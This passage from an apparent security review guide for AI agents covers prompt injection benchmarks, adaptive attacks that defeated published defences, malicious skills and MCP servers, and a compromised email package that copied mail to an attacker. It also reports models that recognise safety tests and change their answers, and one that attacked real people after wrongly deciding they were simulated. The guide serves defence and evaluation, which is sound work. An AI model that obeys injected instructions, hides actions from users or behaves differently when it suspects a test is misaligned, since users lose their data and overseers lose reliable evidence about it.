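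Gemma spotted the language conflict almost perfectly when that was its only task, so Kariyappa and Suh tried having models review each draft before releasing it. This cut failures on rule-following tests by 81% to 99%, depending on the model, and increased the median response time by 48%. Against attackers who adapted, the same check reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by only 30%. A simpler remedy, adding a general reminder of the hierarchy to the context, barely helped GPT-5.3 against those attackers and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more vulnerable. A team that adds a sterner warning after a failed test should therefore rerun the test to check whether the warning helped.

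### Why "never send data outside the company" is not an access control

Kariyappa and Suh illustrate the hierarchy with a similar rule. A system prompt forbids sharing project details with people outside a company, and an outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. The question is just something to report if the user asked the agent to summarize new mail, but it becomes an implied request to disclose the release date if the user asked the agent to respond to new mail.

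The email contains no hidden text and may be innocent. To obey the rule, the model has to recognise that the release date is a project detail, that the sender is an outsider and that including the date in a reply would count as sharing it. It then has to leave the date out of its reply. It could fail at any of these steps, and training makes failure less likely but can't rule it out.

A mail server that rejects outside recipients does so regardless of the agent's instructions. According to OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, authorisation checks need this kind of predictable, auditable enforcement, and developers must not delegate them to the model.

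Data can also leave through web requests, file uploads and calls to an outside supplier's tools, so the reviewer asks for a control on each route. Other prohibitions need similar replacements:

| Sentence in the instructions | What the reviewer asks for |
|---|---|
| Never send data outside the company | The mail server rejects outside recipients, and egress controls block other unapproved destinations |
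| Never approve more than $5,000 a day | The payment system adds up the day's transactions and refuses any that would exceed the limit |
| Show customers only their own records | The database returns only the records that the signed-in customer may see |
| Do not edit your own instruction file | The agent has no write access to the file, or a code owner has to approve the change |

An agent that answers customers has to write to people outside the company, so the reviewer can ask that a person approve its replies or that the agent have no access to confidential project files. If a job needs different levels of access, OWASP recommends dividing it among several agents, each with only the privileges its part requires.

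To find out whether a safety property depends only on the agent's instructions, the reviewer can remove every prohibition from them and trace the paths in the threat model again. If a serious harm becomes possible, only a prohibition was preventing it. The reviewer should still restore the prohibitions afterwards, because they make harmful attempts rarer and cover matters of judgement that no simple rule can express, such as when a customer's complaint needs a person's attention.

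OWASP has been moving in the same direction. In a September announcement, OWASP (2026) quotes Steve Wilson, founder of its Top 10 for LLM applications, as saying that security must assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around it. OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which covers enforcing limits while an agent runs.

### Secrets and hidden context exposure

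Instructions can also do harm by revealing information. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications, which is separate from its list for agents, on August 3. The eighth entry, Hidden Context Exposure, replaces the 2025 entry on system prompt leakage. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, the entry covers everything the application puts in the context but doesn't show to users, including developer instructions, retrieved policy text and tool descriptions. Invicti quotes the entry's advice to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable".

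An attacker may get a model to repeat its instructions, but doesn't always need to. The 2025 entry says that people who use an application and watch its responses can almost certainly work out many of its restrictions without seeing the exact wording. In an open-source project, anyone can read the instruction file.

Credentials are the most serious thing a reviewer can find in a prompt. An attacker who extracts an access key can use it without going through the agent, so none of the agent's own limits apply. The 2025 entry advises keeping secrets in systems that the model doesn't directly access. For example, the software that carries out a tool call can add the key after the model has made its request. If a reviewer finds a key in the instructions, the team has to revoke it as well as delete it, because it may survive in the version history and in logs.

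Other details matter less by themselves but can help with a further attack. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training page from another security company, describes a support chatbot whose prompt contains the code for a premium customer tier. If the application accepts that code as proof of status, an attacker who learns it can pose as a premium customer. Leaked tool descriptions give an attacker tool names and parameters to target. SecureFlag recommends leaving out tools that the task doesn't need and keeping hints about roles and permissions out of the descriptions.

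The severity of a prompt leak depends on what the prompt contained and what relied on its secrecy. OWASP's 2025 entry gives the example of a bank whose chatbot prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. An attacker who learns the figure gains almost nothing if the bank's payment system enforces the limit. But if only the prompt enforces it, the bank has a serious flaw even if nobody extracts the prompt.

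The entry's place on the list is weaker evidence of how often such leaks cause harm. Invicti reports that three-quarters of the ranking came from a vote among practitioners and the rest from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases. Prompt injection ranked first, though the incident data alone would have left it out of the top ten. The list attributes its low incident count to effective defences. Under-reporting could also explain it, since someone can persuade an agent to misuse a permitted tool without exploiting a software bug that a vulnerability database would record.

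## Testing the agent with adversarial inputs

A team has to attack an agent, or hire people to attack it, to find out what it does when an attacker's text reaches the model, because the agent's instructions only show what its operators want it to do. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The rate for the model Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.5% in one test and 63% in another, so a reviewer needs to know how the testers produced a rate before relying on it.

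### How a test is built

A prompt injection test starts with a legitimate task, such as summarising the user's unread mail. The tester puts hostile content where the agent will read it during that task, perhaps in the body of one message. The tester also defines a harmful outcome precisely enough for a program to detect, such as a file from the user's drive being sent to an outside address.

Each run then gets two scores, one for whether the harmful outcome occurred and one for whether the agent still finished the legitimate task. An agent that refuses to open any mail would have a perfect security score but fail every task that requires reading it. A team that adds a defence should measure how often the agent finishes the legitimate task before and after the change, with and without hostile content.

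AgentDojo, a benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich, established much of this pattern. *AgentDojo* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases in four simulated settings: an office suite with email and files, a bank, a travel booking service and the messaging program Slack. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo places hostile text where untrusted data would naturally appear, and ordinary code then checks the environment for effects such as a sent email or a money transfer. The tester therefore doesn't have to trust the agent's account of what it did.

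AgentDojo also gives the agent each harmful task as though the user had requested it. If the agent can't complete a bank transfer even then, its failure to make the transfer under attack isn't evidence that it resisted. Without this check, an agent can look safe only because it is incapable, and it may become vulnerable when the team upgrades the model.

The original paper acknowledged that its attacks were relatively simple and suggested adding agents that process images as well as text. Later benchmarks have filled some of the gaps. *StepGuard* (2026) describes one, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. It also includes third-party instructions that help with the task, which real agents often encounter, for example in a project's notes on how to build its code. A defence that ignores every instruction in outside content could keep attack success low in AgentDyn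 and still fail many of the tasks.

### A public competition

Letting people invent new attacks is the largest departure from AgentDojo's fixed ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with several AI developers and government institutes. The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model failed at least once, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

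In most scenarios, an attack also had to stay hidden from the user to count as successful. In one, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a marketing message contains the hostile text. The attack succeeds if the agent marks a message about a critical deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary and gives the user no hint that anything is wrong. Users tend to read only the final answer, and a tester who does the same would miss this attack too.

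Ordinary code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also graded the final answer for concealment. Participants could see a response before deciding whether to submit the attack for grading, so the success rate depends on whether it counts all attempts or only submissions. Successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The published rates use all attempts, including casual and exploratory ones.

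Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable these agents are within a single turn, because the attackers saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. A stranger sending an email wouldn't normally have this information. But "upper bound" seems too strong for the published rates. Participants varied in skill, a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and a dedicated team with the same information might well do better than the average participant.

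The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, states that Gray Swan held further rounds of the competition through August 2026 and that Reflection is co-sponsoring a bug bounty on indirect prompt injection against production agent harnesses. Attacks on production harnesses are especially relevant to application security because a competition scenario may lack the tools, settings and safeguards of the product customers use.

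### What new attacks did to an old score

A test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed that an agent can score well because it was tested against old attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes how CAISI used AgentDojo to test an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model was then among the most resistant on the benchmark, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

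CAISI staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) red teamers, people who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Together they developed new attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks, so the increase can't be explained by attacks that work only on the tasks used to develop them. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the environment.

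Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the 81% figure can't be applied to current models. The comparison is still useful because both measurements used the same model. A reviewer who had seen only the 11% figure would have badly underestimated what a few capable people could do.

CAISI also added more damaging outcomes to the benchmark: running a program from an untrusted address, sending out large amounts of the user's data, and emailing a personalised phishing message to everyone the user was due to meet. It could frequently get the agent to do all three. A team that tested only the original outcomes would not have measured these.

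An average over different outcomes can also be misleading. CAISI tested five attack tasks, which had an average success rate of 57%. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another combined data theft, deletion and a ransom demand. The second succeeded less often than average but would have done far more damage than the email. A third task, running a malicious script, was serious and often succeeded. A reviewer should therefore ask for a separate success rate for each harmful outcome in the threat model, and set a stricter limit for irreversible ones.

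### Attackers who adapt to the defence

CAISI's exercise used a model without added defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested the 12 published defences mentioned in Willison's post. Some were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Nasr and colleagues used automated attackers that revised their attempts according to the results, and also ran a competition with more than 500 people.

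These are their results for the defences against prompt injection in agents:

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Extra markers or a repeated request keep the model on the user's task | Above 95% for both |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on examples of attacks teaches the model to resist | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector flags hostile text | Above 90% for each |
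| PIGuard | A separate detector flags hostile text | 71% |
| MELON | A second run without the user's request reveals tool calls that came from outside text | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how the defence works |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the two defences in the first row had allowed success rates as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's reported rate had been 2%. Nasr and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to how people build defences. If developers design a defence around known attacks and then test it on similar ones, a low success rate mostly shows that it handles the kinds of attack it was designed for.

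The benchmarks varied, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is better than MELON. Some conditions also favoured the attackers. They had plenty of computing power, and the automated search against detectors received each detector's confidence score, which an outsider wouldn't usually see. But the human attackers had limited information and still succeeded in every case that the researchers evaluated. On a selected subset, people collectively broke all the scenarios, while the automated search broke 69%. Automated attackers may have improved since 2025, but at that time a clean result from an automated tool was weaker evidence than one from skilled people.

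Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system. Attackers can learn about a defence by probing it, and a defence that works only while it stays secret may fail without warning. Some product teams will still resist because a real attacker might not know about the defences. A reviewer can ask who carried out the attacks, what they knew about the defences and whether they could revise an attempt after it failed. Running a script that sends a fixed list of attacks once is a useful check for known problems, but it gives little evidence of how the agent would withstand a determined attacker.

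The study covered defences that rely on prompts, training, detectors or a secret check. Its results don't apply to controls enforced outside the model, such as a mail server that rejects messages to external recipients.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of eventual success. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

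1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 1% and k at 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

A team can also work backwards from the risk it will accept. For an attacker to have at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, the success rate per attempt has to be about 0.05% or lower. The right number of attempts, k, depends on the agent. A stranger can easily send an email assistant hundreds of messages, while someone who opens hundreds of pull requests in a small project will probably attract attention.

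Measured results often depart from this formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a Gray Swan benchmark using very strong attacks, the chance of at least one success was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. CAISI's results were also lower than the formula predicts. When it tried each attack on its five harmful tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, but 25 independent attempts at 57% each would make at least one success practically certain.

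Averaging over scenarios that differ in difficulty explains at least part of this. Suppose each attack attempt has a 2% chance of success in half of an agent's test scenarios and no chance in the other half, for an average of 1%. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will have broken about 87% of the weak ones and none of the others. That is 43% overall, compared with the 63% expected if every scenario had a 1% success rate. For a company whose agent resembles the weak half, the 87% figure is more relevant than the overall average.

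Attackers also learn between attempts, so the attempts aren't independent. Someone who studies each refusal and changes the next attempt may raise p, in which case the formula understates the risk. A defender can lower the chance that later attempts succeed by blocking a sender after the first suspicious message. Repeating the same text may also add little if the model responds similarly each time. In the Gray Swan competition, the ratio of successes to attempts stayed roughly constant for each model, so participants as a whole didn't become noticeably more effective over time. But that ratio averages over hundreds of people who could switch models and scenarios, so it doesn't rule out learning by a persistent individual.

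For these reasons, it is better to measure success after one, ten and 100 attempts at each scenario than to calculate the ten- and 100-attempt figures from the one-attempt figure. Even a success rate of zero should be reported with the number of attempts. If all 200 independent attempts at a scenario fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, because that rate would produce 200 failures in a row about 5% of the time.

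### What filters and classifiers add

An injection filter is software, usually a smaller model trained as a classifier, that looks for attacks separately from the agent's main model. It can examine outside text before the main model reads it. It can also check a requested tool call before the harness runs it, as *StepGuard* does.

A filter can help a good deal against ordinary attackers. If 1% of attempts succeed and a filter stops 95% of the attacks that would have succeeded, the success rate falls to 0.05%. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success drops from 63% to 5%. But if the attacker learns to get nine out of ten of those attacks past the filter, the chance rises back to about 60%. A filter's measured detection rate applies only to attacks like those in its test set, and Nasr and colleagues found that attackers could devise attacks unlike the ones in such sets.

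Some successful attacks read like routine business messages and make no obvious attempt to override the user. A filter that sees such a message out of context can't block it without also blocking many legitimate ones. If an assistant reads 2,000 legitimate messages a day and its filter wrongly flags 1% of them, users lose 20 messages a day, and someone will soon want to switch the filter off. The tester should therefore run the filter on a large sample of the organisation's ordinary content as well as on attacks.

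Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful, because they are fairly easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem in their tests. A filter can also alert the security team, a benefit that an attack success rate doesn't capture. If the team responds by blocking the source, the attacker gets fewer attempts, which may help more than a small improvement in the detection rate. A test can measure this by recording how many attempts an attacker makes before the first alert, and whether anyone responds.

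### Figures from developers and outside testers

AI developers publish prompt injection results in system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, breaks the results down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. VentureBeat reports that attacks in a constrained coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without added safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

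Digital Applied (2026) gives Anthropic's coding result under adaptive attack as 0.41% for the model behind Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, and 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also said that Mythos 5 had the best result until then on an external Gray Swan benchmark. OpenAI published figures for GPT-6 Sol on October 7. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If robustness means the share of attacks that failed, 2.87% of the indirect attacks succeeded.

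Outside testers have measured attack success rates for Google's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the competition was 8.5%, and The Decoder reports rates of up to 92% among rivals of Opus 4.5, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. These models date from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what Google offers now.

| Model | Test conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding, no added safeguards, 200 attempts | 0% |
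| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended reasoning, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same interface, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87%, calculated from 97.13% robustness |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public competition in which most attacks also had to stay hidden, counting every attempt | 8.5% |

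The last column is a poor basis for ranking the developers because the results depend heavily on the test. In Gray Swan's two tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition, which counted every attempt by every participant, and 4.7% of the time for a single attempt in the benchmark that used very strong attacks. This nearly tenfold difference comes from the attacks, scenarios and scoring, and it is larger than many of the differences between models in the table.

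The unit can matter just as much. If 0.41% is the success rate per attempt, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios that attackers broke within 200 attempts, the model is far stronger. OpenAI's 2.87% could likewise come from a few attacks that nearly always work or from many that each work occasionally. A few reliable attacks would be worse for anyone whose agent faces them, but they might be easier to fix.

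Tests also change from one card to the next. Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 partly on a new benchmark. *Gray Swan*, a web page about the company's work for Anthropic, notes that the two companies found grading problems in an established benchmark and published figures for Claude Mythos Preview with corrected grading. Figures from before the correction aren't comparable with later ones.

Comparisons within a single test are safer. The fall from 2.09% to 0.41% is reasonable evidence that the newer Claude model better resists attacks on coding agents. The difference between the coding and screen-use results is evidence that a team shouldn't rely on a coding result when approving an agent that operates a browser. The safeguards clearly helped Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface, but attackers still succeeded more than half the time by the 200th attempt.

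A system card can help a team choose a model and decide what to test first. The team still has to test the agent it plans to release, using that agent's instructions, tools and data. It should run some tests in an isolated environment with the agent's other security controls switched off, to see how often attacks succeed against the model alone. Running the same tests with the controls on shows whether the harmful outcome can still occur.

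### What a passed test leaves open

Even a well-designed test covers only the attacks that someone has tried, and its results can become less reliable as attackers borrow from one another. Dziemian and colleagues found families of attacks that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks developed against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A team with a limited budget might therefore begin with attacks that have succeeded against strong models. Gray Swan offers evaluation on 2,679 successful attacks on request, but does not publish most of the attack text.

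A passing result applies only to the tools and settings tested. If the team gives an email agent a browser, attackers have new places to put hostile text and the agent has new ways to do harm. A new model can also introduce new weaknesses, even if its average score is better. Either change should trigger new tests, including attacks written for the changed agent.

A model may be more careful when it detects a test than it would be in real use. For example, a mailbox with six tidy messages and one suspicious request could reveal the test because it doesn't look much like a real mailbox.

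OpenAI has described the same difficulty with its own models. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that these models can often recognise a test and may then give the answers evaluators expect. It advises software developers to use realistic data and tool responses, since inconsistencies can reveal the test.

Knowing how often a model suspects a test doesn't reveal how much the suspicion changes the results. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure this in Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that examine the model's internal activity, and a judge model then scored each transcript. The judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post argues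 that the system card gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness improved or worsened the behaviour, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reviewer can't simply adjust a test score to allow for the awareness.

A model that suspects it is in a test doesn't always act more carefully. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

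They recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A product team should therefore need better evidence than the model's own explanation to dismiss a failed injection test because "the model knew it wasn't real". Passes also need some caution. Testers can separately record runs in which the model mentions a test, but this won't catch suspicion that the model doesn't express. They can also build test data from the agent's real work, with personal details removed, and compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. That comparison works only if monitors can catch misbehaviour in use, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports signs from pre-deployment testing that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. A direct test of the mail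 server's recipient rule avoids the question of test awareness, because the server's response doesn't depend on what the model suspects.

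## Reviewing dependencies: packages, skills, tool servers and models

The team that builds an agent writes only a small part of what the agent runs and reads. Outside suppliers provide most of the rest, and tests of the finished agent reveal little about a supplier's component that changes a week later. A reviewer has to find out where each component came from and whether the version in use is still the one someone reviewed.

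### What an agent depends on

An agent's supply chain consists of the parts that other people make and the routes by which those parts reach it. Like most software, agents use packages, which are libraries of ready-made code from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. They also depend on things that a conventional dependency review wouldn't cover:

- MCP servers are programs that offer tools to agents. Some run on the user's own machine. Others run on the supplier's computers, where the user can't see the code.
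- Skills are downloadable folders of instructions, often bundled with scripts and a list of packages that the scripts need.
- Agents from other vendors may take on part of a job. To a reviewer they resemble remote servers, because only the requests and replies are visible.
- The model usually comes from another company, as a hosted service or as a file of weights.

A skill's instructions are normally in a file called SKILL.md. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent uses a skill. The model reads SKILL.md, which explains when to use the skill and how to write the command that starts it. The model fills in the command's details from the user's request or from content it has read. The harness then runs the command with the user's privileges. In March 2026, Li and colleagues collected all 48,682 skills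 in ClawHub, the largest public skill registry. About 44% contained executable code, and the rest were only text.

A reviewer can check downloaded model weights by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, with the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since then, but it doesn't show what data the model was trained on, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can corrupt training data. The customer of a hosted model has no file to check and relies on the provider not to change the model without changing its name. For both downloaded and hosted models, most of the evidence has to come from adversarial tests.

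### Code and instructions in one component

A compromised library does harm when a program runs its code. A compromised skill or MCP server, like any compromised tool, can also feed malicious text to the model.

Suppose an agent uses a server that reports the weather. If the server runs on the user's machine, its code could read private files there. Its reply could also include an instruction to email a customer's file to a stranger. A sandbox around the server would stop the first attack but not the second, because the agent's own email tool would send the file. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out that nobody outside the supplier can inspect how a remote server composes its replies. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that one compromised server affects every agent that connects to it.

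Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, examined 157 malicious skills and labelled 632 weaknesses or attack steps in them. They found 84.2% of these in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in executable code. Techniques aimed at the model's behaviour, such as overriding its instructions, made up 33.1% of the total. Much of the rest was conventional attack material placed in the documentation, such as commands to download and run a program. A scan that covers only the scripts would miss most of these weaknesses and attack steps.

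As with project instruction files, reviewers need to see the raw text that the model will receive, because reading the documentation on screen isn't always enough. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted to its service, which checks files with many antivirus scanners.

### How many are malicious or flawed

Liu and colleagues began with 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. They used pattern matching and a language model to select 4,287 suspicious ones, then ran each in an isolated environment with fake credentials and recorded what it did. Of the 762 that showed a warning sign, two researchers independently judged 157 to be malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. More than half of the malicious skills came from one actor who used templates to imitate known brands. The registries removed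 all 157 after the researchers reported them.

That figure is a minimum because each test lasted at most 60 seconds. When the researchers re-examined 413 suspicious skills that had passed, they found that 93.2% contained triggers that had not activated in that time. Some of those triggers may have been harmless, but if many were not, the true number is far above 157.

*SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that one campaign, ClawHavoc, had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry. This higher estimate also needs care, because 800 is less than 2% of the 48,682 skills that Li and colleagues found in March 2026, the same month as the Cisco report. The 20% may describe the registry when it was much smaller.

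*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is a census of the official public registry of MCP servers. In August 2026, Kraishan downloaded the records of all 21,643 servers and scanned the source code of 14,353 for known patterns. The scan flagged 11.1% for at least one serious weakness, or about 7.6% after Kraishan hand-checked a sample and corrected for false alarms. Most of these servers accepted network connections without authentication, which is a careless default and not a sign of malice. The scan found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, but it could detect only obvious ones. It also missed a third of the registry's servers, mostly because Kraishan could not fetch their source code.

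Honest mistakes in skills are more common than malice. Among the ClawHub skills whose package versions Li and colleagues could determine, 49.6% depended on a version with a publicly known vulnerability, but text supplied by the agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the affected skills. Flaws in the skills' own scripts were rarer but more dangerous. The researchers confirmed that in 315 skills, input from the agent could lead to running an attacker's commands, and they successfully exploited 21 of the 22 such flaws they tried in a sandbox. A reviewer with limited time should therefore read a skill's own scripts before working through package alerts.

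### Checks before approval

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to verify that third-party components come from trusted sources, keep a registry of them, and restrict agents to approved tools and versions. In practice this involves several checks, each with its own gaps:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A copy that the named company never published | A harmful component from its real author |
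| Publisher | A new account with no history | An invented history, a stolen account or a developer who turns malicious |
| Lookalike names | Small differences in spelling | The identical name in a different registry |
| Requested permissions | Access that the task doesn't need | Misuse of access that it does need |
| Pinned version | An update that nobody reviewed | Flaws in the pinned version, and changes on a remote server |
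| Approved list | A component that someone added without review | A later change to a component on the list |
| Bill of materials | Which agents contain a part that turns out to be harmful | Whether a part is safe, and parts that arrive while the agent runs |

Reviewers can best check a dependency's origin by following the link in the supplier's own documentation. A registry search may lead to an impostor, and a listing is weak evidence that anyone has vetted the dependency. According to SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain*, nine of 11 MCP marketplaces accept submissions without vetting them.

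Tool names can also clash inside the agent. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes a malicious server that offers a tool with the same name as a legitimate one. If the harness doesn't separate tools by server, it may call the wrong tool, so the reviewer should check the full set of connected tools as well as each new one.

Attackers can fake a publisher's reputation. UpGuard reports that SmartLoader, an established malware operation, spent three months building five fake GitHub accounts made to look like a developer community. In February 2026 it submitted a malicious copy of an MCP server for the Oura fitness ring to a legitimate registry. Popularity among real users is also a weak guide to security. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its number of weaknesses, although the most popular tenth did somewhat better than the rest.

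Permissions limit the damage when the other checks fail, but a genuine email tool needs permission to send email, so a malicious one can request the same access without raising suspicion.

Pinning means fixing the exact version to install, so that updates take effect only after someone approves them. It can also preserve old flaws. Of the ClawHub skills with vulnerable dependencies, 78.3% had at least one vulnerability that was already public when the author published the skill. Six months later, 88.7% of the vulnerability alerts still applied. Skill authors had removed the vulnerable package in only 1.7% of cases, although more than half of these skills had a new version. Teams that pin versions therefore also need a routine for reviewing and adopting security fixes.

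An agent's bill of materials should record not only its packages but also the exact model version, each skill and its hash, and each MCP server with its version, network address and tool definitions. The team has to save the tool definitions itself, because the public MCP registry doesn't store them. If a skill turns out to be malicious, the security team can use these records to find every affected agent in minutes, though the records don't make any component safe.

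### Change after approval

On September 15, 2025, a developer published the npm package postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email through the email service Postmark. Postmark says the package was an impersonation that built trust over 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then began blind-copying every email to an outside server. Koi, the security company that discovered this, found that the developer had copied Postmark's legitimate code and added a single line. The tool still reported each email as sent, so its output gave the agent no sign of the change.

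ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the malicious version to September 17, two days after the first upload. The 15 clean versions before it were therefore all released within two days. Release counts are easy to inflate, so reviewers should look at release dates instead.

Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the attacker, but this is a guess that assumes a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads represented active organisations, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox reports 1,643 total downloads, which doesn't show how many people used the package.

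Two of the checks would have prevented this. Postmark had not published its MCP server on npm, so a reviewer who started from its documentation would not have found the package there. A team that had pinned an earlier version would have avoided the malicious update. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but that did not remove it from machines that already had it, so teams needed an inventory to find those copies.

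Skills can change in the same way. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports research by Zenity Labs on attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads.

A skill's behavior can change after approval even if its files don't, because the skill can direct agents to instructions hosted elsewhere. In June 2026 the security company AIR published a harmless-looking skill that sent agents to a web address for further instructions, then later replaced the content at that address. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and that AIR says it reached 26,000 agents. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) follows the traces that the test left on GitHub and cautions that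 AIR sells security products. Examining the skill's files could not have revealed what the address would later contain. A reviewer should have the linked instructions copied into the skill before approving it, or reject the skill.

Remote MCP servers can change without any download. *ETDI* (2025) explains that once a user has approved a tool, standard MCP clients typically don't fetch its definition again to check it. If the tool's name stays the same, the user gets no new request for approval.

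Several studies have measured how often such changes occur:

| Study | What it examined | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 8,900 registry servers with more than one version | 51.1% changed their description, packages or address, and 4.2% moved to a different host under the same name |
| *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) | Tools in the first versions of MCP servers | 32.5% had changed by the latest version, and suppliers had withdrawn another 22.1% |
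| *ProbeID* (2026) | Tools on 16 servers, compared over up to 77 days | Seven tools gave different answers although every server's recorded version stayed the same |

Most of these changes are probably innocent. Kraishan says so of the 370 servers that moved to a different host, and a rewritten registry description may only correct a typing mistake. One of the tools in *ProbeID* reports current conditions, which naturally vary. But an approval can quickly become out of date. Of the servers in Kraishan's census that changed at all, at least half did so on the day they first appeared. Someone also has to check the moves, because neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

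The best protection depends on where the component runs. For skills and local servers, the organisation can keep its own copy of the reviewed files and install only from that copy. For remote servers, the harness can save the address and tool definitions at approval and refuse to connect if either later changes. Kraishan recommends that clients pin hosts and packages in this way and report any deviation to the user.

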